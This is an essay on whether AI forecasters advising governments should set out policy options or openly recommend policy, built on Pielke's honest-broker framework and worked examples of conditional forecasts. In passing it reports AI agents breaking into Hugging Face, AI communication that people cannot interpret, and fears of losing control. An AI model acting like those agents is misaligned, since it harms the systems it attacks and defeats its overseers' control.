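# Honest brokers and issue advocates: what role AI forecasters should take when they advise governments

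## Forecasters, governments and the roles an expert adviser can take

AI forecasters are people or organisations that publish estimates of how artificial intelligence will develop or what harm it may do. Governments seek them out because laws on AI have to fit systems that nobody has built yet. Many forecasters also want particular laws. A forecaster who tells a senator when AI might gain a dangerous capability may also recommend what to do about it, or may instead explain the options and uncertainties and leave the decision to officials. Scientists who advise governments were debating which of these roles to take long before AI forecasters joined them, and much of the debate uses terms that Roger Pielke Jr., an American scholar of science policy, set out in 2007.

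### Who the forecasters are

Trend researchers measure some aspect of AI over time and extrapolate from it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the length of software tasks that the best models can complete on their own about half the time. The UK's Government Office for Science, citing METR and the research group Epoch AI, reports in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every three months.

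Organisers of forecasting tournaments, such as the Forecasting Research Institute, ask many people, including generalists with good forecasting records and specialists, to estimate the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date. When the event is a harm caused by AI, the answer is a risk estimate. Scenario writers instead describe in detail how events could unfold, as the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, did in *AI 2027*.

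Evaluators test existing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and many also make forecasts. The British government's evaluator, the AI Security Institute, publishes the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the private evaluator Apollo Research, has co-written a forecast of what AI agents will be able to do. In testimony to the US House of Representatives for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Meserole (2026) called that forecast largely accurate.

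Staff at AI companies also make forecasts, mostly out of public view, and their employers are sometimes reluctant to give numbers. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reported on a New York City Council hearing where former insiders warned of losing control of AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was.

### How they reach governments

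Some of this work reaches officials because they commissioned it or wrote it themselves. The Government Office for Science built its scenarios with experts from universities and industry, and more than 70 experts contributed to the first set in 2023. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), at the research organisation RAND, wrote about forecasting methods for US government analysts in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*.

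Hearings are the most visible way for forecasters to advise governments. On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee met to discuss "rogue" AI agents, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) lists among the witnesses METR's president Chris Painter, Hobbhahn of Apollo, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and once worked at OpenAI forecasting AI progress. Other briefings are private. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged one for both parties that same month, and *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) gives the speakers as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an investigator of the Hugging Face incident.

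Almost anyone can contribute to a consultation, but forecasters of catastrophe seem to have made little use of one of the largest. Only one of the 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI mentions "takeover", according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay that urges AI safety researchers to do more advocacy.

Advisory panels are the most formal route. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts, including Hobbhahn, to a scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, each member must publish a declaration of interests and may not take instructions from anyone.

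Hobbhahn has published a forecast, recommended policy to senators and joined a panel with a duty of independence. None of this is improper, but he has different obligations to his listeners in each role, and they can't tell which apply if he is described only as an "expert".

### Pielke's four roles

*The Honest Broker* (Pielke, 2007) provides terms for the roles an expert adviser can take. It opens with a visitor looking for somewhere to eat and four ways a local might help. A pure scientist hands over the government's dietary guidelines and takes no further interest. A science arbiter acts like a hotel concierge and answers whatever factual questions the visitor asks. An issue advocate steers the visitor to one restaurant. An honest broker gives the visitor information on all the restaurants in town and lets them pick. *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics* (Pielke, 2012),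 the online edition of the opening chapter, cautions that these are ideal types and that real behaviour only comes closer to one or another.

When Pielke told the story in a talk, the advocate sent him to McDonald's. According to The Working Waterfront, he thought a visitor should then ask whether the advocate owns stock in the company or has a nephew who works there. The recommendation might still be good, but the visitor cannot judge it without knowing something about the person who made it.

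A review in American Scientist (2008) describes the two-by-two matrix behind the story. One axis has two views of science. In the "linear model", knowledge comes first and agreement on the facts should lead to action. In the "stakeholder model", science relevant to policy involves values, and the people who will use it have a say in how scientists produce it. The other axis has two views of democracy, which Pielke names after James Madison, the fourth US president, and the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. In Madison's view, experts lend their knowledge to competing interest groups, while in Schattschneider's they make the options clear to whoever has to decide.

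| | Linear model of science | Stakeholder model of science |
|---|---|---|
| **Madison: groups compete** | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| **Schattschneider: experts clarify choices** | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

All four roles have a counterpart in AI forecasting. A researcher who only publishes the trend in task length is close to a pure scientist. Hobbhahn briefly acted as a science arbiter at the Senate hearing, when Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," meaning that it had already happened.

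Kokotajlo's statement at the same hearing was issue advocacy that included a forecast. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, put the chance that companies will succeed in automating AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He then recommended far more transparency about what happens inside AI companies. He also recommended reducing the share of computing power that goes to AI research and development to perhaps 10%, from what he said was around half at OpenAI and Anthropic.

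An honest broker at that table would have presented Kokotajlo's cut in computing power alongside other measures, including some he dislikes, and told the senators what to expect from each. Adler (2007), in *Devaluing Science*, quotes the book's definition, in which the broker expands or at least clarifies the scope of choice so that decision-makers can narrow it according to their own values. Pielke's later restatement of the framework, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, gives the everyday example of travel websites, which list flights and prices without telling anyone where to go. He adds that readers focus too much on the word "honest". It refers to a commitment to keep the options in view, and an advocate can be just as truthful as a broker.

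### Stealth advocacy

The 2007 book also describes stealth advocacy, an abuse of these roles. A stealth advocate poses as a pure scientist or an arbiter, claiming only to report the science, and uses the authority of that role to push for a policy. In a later blog post, *Five Modes of Science Engagement*, Pielke (2015) counted stealth advocacy as a separate category.

Pielke's clearest example is the common claim that, according to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, the world must cut emissions by 50% by 2030. This claim leaves out a condition. In the Free Mind Podcast's *Roger Pielke Jr. Podcast Transcript* (2023), he explains that the cut follows if the world wants a given chance of keeping warming to 1.5 degrees. Governments negotiated that target, and climate science can work out what it implies. Pielke's book also accuses the IPCC itself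 of stealth advocacy, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* notes.

AI forecasters can easily make the same omission. Suppose a forecaster says that the evidence requires a halt to the training of larger models. The full claim is that if a government wants to keep the chance of catastrophe below some level, and if no less drastic measure would do that, it should halt the training. The forecaster may have evidence for the second condition, but the first is a preference about risk, and the short version leaves out whose preference it is.

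Pielke does not object to advocates who are open about being advocates. *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the ninth chapter of the book (Pielke, 2007), credits them with "a noble role in any democracy". In the interview, the host, Matt Burgess, imagined a scientist who states the condition, explains a personal worry about missing the target and then calls for an end to oil, and Pielke found that "perfectly fine". Pielke goes further in *The Most Important Questions for Scientists to Ask About Advocacy*, where he dismisses the question of whether scientists should advocate as trivial, because of course they should. He would rather they asked why, how and with what consequences.

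Some officials demand recommendations. In October 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that alarm about AI without solutions is not leadership (Stan 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). He was talking about the AI companies, but a forecaster who offers only a probability of disaster is open to the same complaint.

In restating his argument, Pielke writes that a healthy system needs all four roles. He tells his students that he does not care which they choose, though he advises against stealth advocacy. He worries about the balance between the roles, because experts become advocates by default, so there is rarely a shortage of them, while arbiters and brokers need institutions to support them. Readers have nevertheless taken him to want everyone to be a broker, and naturalsciences.ch, a Swiss science portal, presents him as arguing explicitly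 for that role.

### Tornadoes, abortion and AI

Which role suits an expert adviser depends on how far people agree on values and how uncertain the facts are. Pielke (2012) illustrates this with a thought experiment in *Values*, the online edition of the book's fourth chapter. About fifty people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is approaching and must decide whether to go down to the basement. They all want to survive, so the only open questions are when and where the storm will arrive and how strong it will be. An expert who can answer those questions has all but made the decision for them. If the same people had to decide whether to permit abortion in their community, no amount of new facts would bring the two sides together, because they want different things.

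People also use information differently in the two situations. *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (Pannell Discussions, 2007) reproduces Pielke's list of contrasts. People facing the tornado use facts to evaluate their alternatives and want a comprehensive analysis, while people in the abortion debate use facts to justify a position they already hold, so a selective analysis suits them better. In that debate, even a risk estimate that would help people facing a tornado is used to argue for one side.

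A science arbiter is enough when a tornado is coming. Dotson (2022) explains in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* that when uncertainty is high and values are in dispute, Pielke leaves experts two options, advocacy or brokering. Pielke's critics object that the border between these two kinds of political situation moves as knowledge grows.

The largest questions about AI involve far more uncertainty than the tornado example. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically everything, may arrive as soon as next year. The British government's scenarios for 2030 range from AI that beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks to AI that beats experts at virtually all of them, and the officials who wrote them declined to say how likely each one is. *Advancing science- and evidence-based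 AI policy*, an article in the journal *Science*, separates harms that AI already causes, such as scams and sexual imagery made without consent, from those with only partial evidence, such as large effects on jobs, AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. Experts make very different predictions about the second group.

Values divide people just as sharply. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes a proposal to outlaw superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry. A week later, at the Senate hearing, Senator Joni Ernst argued for developing AI further while strengthening safeguards, because she thought China would not pause if America did. Part of that dispute is factual. Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let autonomous agents operate unchecked,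 and a China specialist could help settle that. How much danger to accept in order to stay ahead is a question of values, which no specialist can settle for the senators.

Smaller questions in AI policy are much closer to the tornado case. Another witness, Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos, told the senators about an attacker who used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system tried thousands of possible passwords, but the attack failed because the utility had replaced its default credentials. Nobody wants water utilities to be hacked, and the remedy is cheap and well understood, so an expert who tells utilities to change their passwords is hardly overriding anyone's values. Different questions in AI policy therefore belong at different points on the scale. The dispute over how fast companies should build more powerful systems belongs near the abortion end,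 and forecasters' numbers attract the most attention in that dispute.

### Why a forecast does not settle a policy

A small calculation shows why better forecasts might not end such disputes, even if every forecaster agreed.

Suppose that the chance of an AI disaster is 5%, and that a proposed law would cut it to 3%. The second figure is a conditional forecast, a forecast on the assumption that the law takes effect. Suppose also that two officials accept both figures and value the avoidance of the disaster at 1,000 units. The benefit of the law is the drop in probability multiplied by the loss:

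(0.05 − 0.03) × 1,000 = 20

The law also has drawbacks, perhaps slower medical research or lost ground to a rival country. One official rates these at 10 and adopts the law, for a net gain of 10. The other rates them at 40 and rejects it, because adopting it would mean a net loss of 20. They agree on every probability. If they also expect the same practical consequences, they differ only in how much they mind those consequences.

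Forecasts still matter a good deal, as a change in the law's expected effect makes plain:

| Chance of disaster with the law (5% without it) | Benefit of the law | Official who prices the cost at 10 | Official who prices the cost at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 5 | rejects | rejects |
| 3% | 20 | adopts | rejects |
| 0.5% | 45 | adopts | adopts |

Both officials reject the law if it cuts the chance by less than one percentage point, and both adopt it if it cuts the chance by more than four. These are cases of tornado politics, because the officials' disagreement over costs doesn't affect the outcome. Between one and four points, the decision depends on their values, because the forecast alone doesn't settle it.

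The size of the original risk does not affect the result. A law that reduced the chance of disaster from 50% to 48% would also be worth 20. An official therefore cannot decide whether to adopt a law from a risk estimate alone, however frightening it is. The official also needs the conditional forecast, which is usually harder to get. Kokotajlo gave the senators a probability for automated AI research and said that his proposed cut in computing power would significantly slow the race toward it. In his spoken statement he did not estimate how much the cut would reduce the chance of disaster, so even a senator who fully accepted his 50% could not calculate what the cut was worth.

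Some forecasters have tried to close that gap. The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting published five AI forecasts and invited people to turn them into short briefs for a named political leader, with the main options and a recommendation. It received 29 briefs. The organiser's account, *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, reduces policy to two predictions, what the future is likely to be and how an intervention would change that likelihood, which correspond to the 5% and the 3%. It leaves out the values of 10 and 40, and a brief cannot reach a recommendation without assuming values like these, whether or not its author writes them down.

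A broker would estimate the probabilities of outcomes under a whole range of laws and let officials decide how much each outcome matters. Pielke doubts that one person can do this well, especially on a heated subject. Experts disagree about what the science says and which options exist, everyone has biases, and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy. He concludes that brokering and arbitration are both "best done by committee", preferably an authoritative one with good connections to policymakers. He accepts that a broker may be unnecessary when advocacy groups together cover the full range of choices.

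Committees on AI exist, but the European and British examples have a narrower role than an honest broker's. The EU's scientific panel warns regulators of systemic risks and advises them on how to classify and evaluate AI models, which is mostly a science arbiter's work. The Government Office for Science left British policy out of its five scenarios so that departments could test their own plans against them. It leaves each department to compare laws for itself.

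## The case for setting out options without recommending one

Defenders of brokering begin with accountability. The two officials in the earlier example accepted the same forecasts but disagreed about a law because one rated its drawbacks at 10 and the other at 40. Voters can remove a senator who gives such drawbacks too little or too much weight, but they cannot remove a forecaster. A forecaster who recommends the law has chosen a weight on the senator's behalf, and unless the recommendation states that weight, the senator cannot replace it with another.

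Officials who work on AI seem able to judge for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Between April and July 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, including retired generals and people now serving in government. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) reports that over half put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at or above the level they consider acceptable. To answer, they needed an estimate of the risk, which a forecaster could improve, and a limit they set themselves.

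Brokers may also help end deadlocks because, Pielke argues, a new option can move a debate forward when more evidence would not. The two officials disagree about the broad law, though each values it at 20 before costs. Suppose a broker finds a narrower law that cuts the chance of disaster from 5% to 3.5%. Both officials value this law at 15 before costs, but one puts its drawbacks at 3 and the other at 12. Both therefore gain, by 12 and 3 respectively, without changing their views.

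Many such options are possible between Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence and Ernst's continued development with stronger safeguards. The economist Jason Abaluck proposes one in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). A set of AI systems would get read-only access to the code and training runs of every leading lab and forecast the chance of particular disasters if the lab's plans went ahead. A high enough forecast would trigger a pause, which would end once the forecast had fallen for a fixed period. A senator who thinks the danger is small and a more worried colleague could both vote for this, the first expecting no pause and the second expecting one.

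They would still have to agree on the trigger level, which depends on how much risk they will accept. Abaluck mostly leaves that open, though he thinks a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. He is also an advocate for his own scheme, so new options don't have to come from brokers. A broker could help by comparing his scheme with its rivals on equal terms. But adding options can also make it easier to delay, because anyone who wants nothing to happen can always ask for time to study one more.

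In a dispute this heated, it is hard to find a source that every side will use. If Sanders and Ernst each bring their own forecasters, each can dismiss the other's numbers, and they remain as divided on the facts as on everything else. Defenders of brokering conclude that some experts should refrain from making recommendations, so that both senators can use the same figures. Among AI forecasters, Epoch AI has adopted this restraint most explicitly.

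### Epoch AI's refusal to recommend

Epoch AI collects data on AI models and the hardware that runs them, builds tests of what the models can do, and publishes the trends it finds. It says on its *Funders* page that it does not lobby or advocate for specific policies. It works with governments and will point out the consequences of a policy, but it makes no policy recommendations. As an organisation, it also takes no position on whether progress in AI is good for the world, and its staff disagree on the question. Some of its projects may speed up AI development and others may slow it down, but it says that it chooses them for what they add to public understanding.

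Individual employees have more freedom. Jaime Sevilla, the director, writes in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the organisation encourages staff to offer their personal opinions. He does not expect to agree with every decision its work informs, but he thinks people will make better decisions on average if they know more about AI. Two of Epoch AI's co-founders went on to start very different organisations. Hobbhahn started Apollo Research, while Tamay Besiroglu left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which aims to enable AI to automate work. An organisation with an official view on how fast AI should advance would have struggled to keep both co-founders for long.

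Sevilla illustrates where the line falls with compute thresholds, which limit a regulation to developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Epoch AI might estimate how many developers a proposed threshold would cover, and add that keeping the number small will require a higher threshold. That advice applies only if lawmakers want to keep the number small, so a lawmaker who would rather regulate more companies can accept the estimate and leave the threshold where it is.

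Epoch AI supplies facts far more often than options, so in Pielke's terms this is mostly not brokering. Much of its output doesn't respond to a question from an official, which makes it close to pure science. Its technical consultations for the EU's AI Office look more like science arbitration. The threshold example goes a step further, because it shows a lawmaker what follows from a choice. A broker would go on to estimate how many developers the regulation would cover at several thresholds, and how many would be covered if it ignored computing power and applied instead to companies above a certain size or to models that pass certain tests. Lawmakers would also need to know how far each version would reduce the risk, which can't be learned from a count of developers.

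Epoch AI's example therefore supports withholding recommendations better than it supports the more ambitious role of broker. Epoch has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and also with the British government and METR, so organisations with different interests in regulation are willing to use its work. But they may just want good data and good tests, and might have worked with Epoch even if it lobbied. Epoch is also not neutral in its choice of subjects. It describes its view of which questions matter most as "opinionated", and a lawmaker who relies on its data will know more about the subjects it chose than about others.

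### Conditional forecasts of AI policy

To get from facts to options, a broker needs conditional forecasts for each law under consideration. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* shows what these can look like. Researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

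The median expert's answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% when the researchers asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% when the researchers added two safeguards: AI companies would keep their models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

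An official can put these figures into the earlier formula. If AI did spread that ability, the safeguards would lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. The official can then decide whether that justifies the burden on DNA companies and the loss of openly available models. The study's summary recommends neither safeguard. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* page, conditional policy forecasts are meant to identify "the most promising policy solutions", and ranking solutions by promise requires deciding what matters.

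In 2023 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, tried the method on a wider range of AI policies. It worked with the Future of Life Institute, which had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development, so advocates evidently find conditional forecasts useful too. About 20 people took part in a two-day workshop, and on average five or six of them answered each question. Some questions were about how likely a policy was after a warning incident, and others were about how likely a more drastic development was with and without a policy. One pair of answers about hardware policy put the chance of more than ten actors being at the forefront of AI in 2030 at 51% in one case and 68% in the other. The organisers described such figures as having "low to moderate resilience".

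Some conditional forecasts are less useful to an official than they look, because they predict the official's own choice. In *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts who would build the first AI system of a specified advanced kind, assuming it appeared in the United States by 2035. On average, the respondents gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it, with a range of 11% to 61%. That 34% was split among several forms of project, including 14% for a consortium and 4% for a government laboratory. These estimates would be useful to an AI company making long-term plans. But an official choosing between a consortium and a laboratory needs to know what would happen under each, which the estimates don't show.

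### How a good law can look dangerous

Even an accurate pair of conditional forecasts can make a helpful law look harmful. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a warning incident, such as a serious but contained attack by AI agents. An incident would alarm lawmakers, raising the chance that they require AI developers to hold a licence from 10% to 80%. It would also be a sign that AI systems are more dangerous than people had thought, so the risk of a later disaster would be higher. Licensing halves that risk in both cases, from 20% to 10% after an incident and from 2% to 1% without one.

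| Course of events | Probability | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, then licensing | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 10% |
| Incident, no licensing | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 20% |
| No incident, licensing | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 1% |
| No incident, no licensing | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 2% |

A conditional forecast for licensing averages the two rows in which licensing passes, weighted by their probabilities:

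(0.24 × 0.10 + 0.07 × 0.01) ÷ 0.31 ≈ 8.0%

The forecast for no licensing averages the other two:

(0.06 × 0.20 + 0.63 × 0.02) ÷ 0.69 ≈ 3.6%

Both figures are correct. Disaster is more than twice as likely in futures with licensing as in futures without it, even though licensing always halves the risk. About 77% of the futures with licensing include a warning incident, compared with about 9% of those without it. News that licensing had passed would therefore be bad news, because it would suggest that a warning incident had occurred. An official who read the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of the law would reject the law because it seemed to increase the risk.

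The same thing happened in a forecast of an actual AI policy. FutureSearch, a company that sells forecasts made by AI systems, asked the model Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause an event that did more than $1 billion in damage. According to FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the model put the chance at 62% if US legislation paused the training of the most advanced AI before the end of 2026, and at 8% if it didn't. It gave such a pause only a 1.5% chance of passing. According to its written reasoning, a president and Congress so keen on AI would probably accept a pause only after a severe shock, and that shock would account for the damage.

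Human forecasters reason in similar ways. In the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some participants expected warning events to lead to protective mandates before AI could cause a catastrophe on the largest scale. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% if AI advances rapidly and 0.08% if it advances slowly. This difference does not measure the benefit of a law that slows AI down. Progress might be slow because of a recession or a technical dead end, and a law would have side effects that those futures lack.

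### How to ask what a law would do

An official who is considering a licensing law wants to know what would happen if the government adopted it, whether or not an incident had made that likely. Statisticians write this as P(disaster | do(licensing)), where "do" means that somebody sets the condition and doesn't merely observe it. In the example, the calculation keeps the chance of an incident at 30% on both sides:

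With licensing: 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 3.7%

Without licensing: 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 7.4%

Licensing now halves the risk, as it should. For officials who value avoiding a disaster at 1,000 units, that is worth 37 units. The official who puts the law's drawbacks at 10 units adopts it, and the one who puts them at 40 narrowly rejects it. Using the conditional forecasts, both would have thought the law did 44 units of harm even before counting its drawbacks.

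A broker can get these figures by asking for the chance of an incident, and then for the risk in each of the four rows of the table. This only works if the broker has thought of the incident. In the 2022 blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation*, dynomight explains that the questions have to cover everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, and leave out anything the decision influences. For example, if licensing would also make a warning incident less likely, assuming a 30% chance with or without licensing would hide part of its benefit.

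Randomisation avoids the difficulty. If a coin toss decides whether a measure goes ahead, its adoption reveals nothing about the state of the world, and any difference between the two forecasts must come from the measure. dynomight suggests that decision-makers leave a small share of their choices to chance and let forecasters' bets count only in those cases. A foundation that funds research could do this with a few of its grants. No legislature is going to pass a licensing law by tossing a coin, but a forecaster can still imagine that it did. A broker might therefore word the question like this:

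> Suppose that a coin toss next month decides whether the attached licensing bill becomes law, and that the result stands until 2030. What is the chance of an AI disaster, as defined below, by the end of 2030 if the bill becomes law? What is the chance if it does not?

FutureSearch uses different wording for the same purpose. Its system forecasts the outcome under each alternative as if it were in the room with the decision-maker, allowing for other people's reactions. The company thinks this works under four conditions: a specific person must be making the decision, and that person must supply the context, have to decide soon and find the decision hard to reverse. A grant usually meets all four. A bill before Congress fails at least the first, because hundreds of people vote on it, and FutureSearch admits that its method did not fix the example of the pause. The method would better suit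 an agency head who can issue a rule alone.

The answer will also depend on the details of the law. Abaluck therefore relies on ordinary conditional forecasts for his trigger, though he accepts that forecasts of what each regulation would change are more relevant to a decision. He thinks ordinary forecasts can show that some action is needed without showing which. Governments also act in ways that nobody has thought to ask about. The survey from mid-2026 asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

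### How well the method works in late 2026

Forecasts of a law's effect are hard to check because no one can observe what happens both with and without the law. Randomised trials are one of the few ways to test whether forecasters can predict effects at all. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and gave them eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the results with predictions from 77 forecasters. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology.

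| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Novices who completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to help novices a great deal, but the trial found no statistically significant effect. So few novices succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, though it is unlikely to have missed one as large as the median forecaster predicted. A broker who had used those predictions in mid-2025 to estimate the benefit of restricting novices' access to AI would have overstated it. Models have improved a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence of what AI could do for a novice now. It is still a reason for caution about effect forecasts, since the outcome of a single well-defined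 experiment ought to be easier to predict than the effect of a law.

AI systems could make conditional forecasts much cheaper. By July 2026 several had probably matched superforecasters on ordinary questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse when the institute tested them on conditional questions about a year earlier. In November the experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters, and expected gradual improvement. They also suggested a way to answer causal questions. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many to put to a human panel, but an AI system could forecast every one.

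*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), by the institute's researchers, tests how accurate such answers are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which civilisations compete over hundreds of turns. The researchers save a game, make one change, such as giving a civilisation 500 extra gold, and play out the game both with and without it. They can then score a forecast of the change's effect. Lee and colleagues describe the causal part as a demonstration so far, and warn that skill at predicting opponents who follow fixed rules may not carry over to people who adapt. AI companies might adapt to a licensing law by looking for ways around it.

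Conditional forecasts about AI also have the weaknesses of ordinary forecasts about AI. Alexander writes that both the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it solved one.

### Whether officials want a recommendation

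One objection to brokering is that busy officials want to be told what to do. Bessent's complaint about alarm without solutions suggests this, as do accounts from people who have worked in government. In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a former policy lead at the British Treasury describes asking dozens of officials about large forecasting reports. Most laughed and said they had no time, and others asked what the forecasting platforms were. Britain and American intelligence have both closed their internal forecasting markets.

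However, the lack of a recommendation may not have been the problem. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* describes reports that hardly anyone reads, and adding a recommendation would not get them read. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 intelligence professionals and national security officials who knew the American market. The explanations they set out to test include the difficulty of fitting crowd forecasts into fast-moving reports, distrust of algorithms that analysts don't fully understand, and a lack of professional rewards for using the forecasts. All of these would apply just as much to a forecast that came with a recommendation. Even the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in advice of this kind, has found national security practitioners very difficult to reach, as one of its directors said at the launch of the survey that Mauro describes.

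Some of what officials ask for is close to what a broker offers. In the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), the forecaster Michael Story recalls Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser early in the pandemic, saying that some of the most useful material he received and circulated was explanation rather than forecasting. It helped people understand what was going on and think about their options and the likely consequences. That supports setting out options, but it also counts against brokers who supply only a table of probabilities. To judge what happens if Parliament weakens the licensing bill, a minister needs to know why licensing would halve the risk, not just that it would cut it from 7.4% to 3.7%.

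*The role of evidence in policy formation and implementation* (2013), a New Zealand report from the Office of the Prime Minister's Science Advisory Committee, has a passage at the front that likewise describes public servants' job as helping ministers "to understand the options and choices they have". Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, was more explicit about where advice should stop. She told a conference in June 2026, "I want predictive capability to take me up to the point of decision," with human judgment and responsibility after that (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). She was talking about software, but her reason was that somebody accountable has to make the decision, which applies to outside experts as well.

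These remarks come from a few people, none of whom was comparing the same advice with and without a recommendation. They do suggest that officials want help with a decision, though not necessarily to have it made for them. At the same Harvard event, Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that many forecasters start from the academic literature but should start from the questions policymakers care about.

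A broker can also report a break-even point, which is nearly as convenient as a recommendation. In the licensing example, the law is worth adopting if its costs come to less than 37 units, or 3.7% of the harm a disaster would do. An official with two minutes to spare can use that figure, and decides whether the costs fall below it using only their own values. Epoch AI's point about compute thresholds has the same form, because it describes what lawmakers would need to do to get a particular result.

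The briefs in the Swift Centre's competition followed a four-page template like the papers political leaders often receive. They combined options with a recommendation, so the two kinds of advice can fit together. An outside forecaster could supply the options and forecasts and leave the recommendation to a civil servant who knows the minister's priorities and answers to the minister for the advice.

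That division of labour depends on civil servants having time to do the rest, and the competition's organiser doubts that many do. According to *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, departments have less and less capacity and move from one crisis to the next. Its author has had the most success by skipping the early stages and handing over fully drafted legislation or advice. A broker could draft three rival bills and provide a forecast for each, but that would take far more work than drafting one, and the department might adopt an advocate's bill before all three were ready.

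## The case for forecasters openly recommending policy

One of the main arguments for advocacy starts from Pielke's own tornado example. An expert who tells the people in an auditorium to go down to the basement is making a recommendation, and nobody would want to hear a list of alternatives first. Defenders of advocacy think a forecaster who expects a disaster from AI has the same duty to recommend action.

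### A duty to warn

Forecasters have a duty to recommend policy when the stakes are grave and they have unusual knowledge. Kokotajlo told the senators that he resigned from OpenAI partly to speak more freely about where the industry was heading. Someone in his position knows things that officials need and can't easily learn elsewhere.

An official who has never studied the danger from AI may not know what to do with an estimate of it, while a forecaster who has studied it for years has usually thought about remedies too. Reporting the estimate might still be enough. In the comments on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a 2023 essay by Leahy and Gabe, one reader argued that company heads who put the risk of disaster at even 10% should give elected governments that figure in full when asked. Officials may well ignore a forecaster's recommendations. Kokotajlo expected them to ignore his, but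 in Axios' *First look* he maintained that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good".

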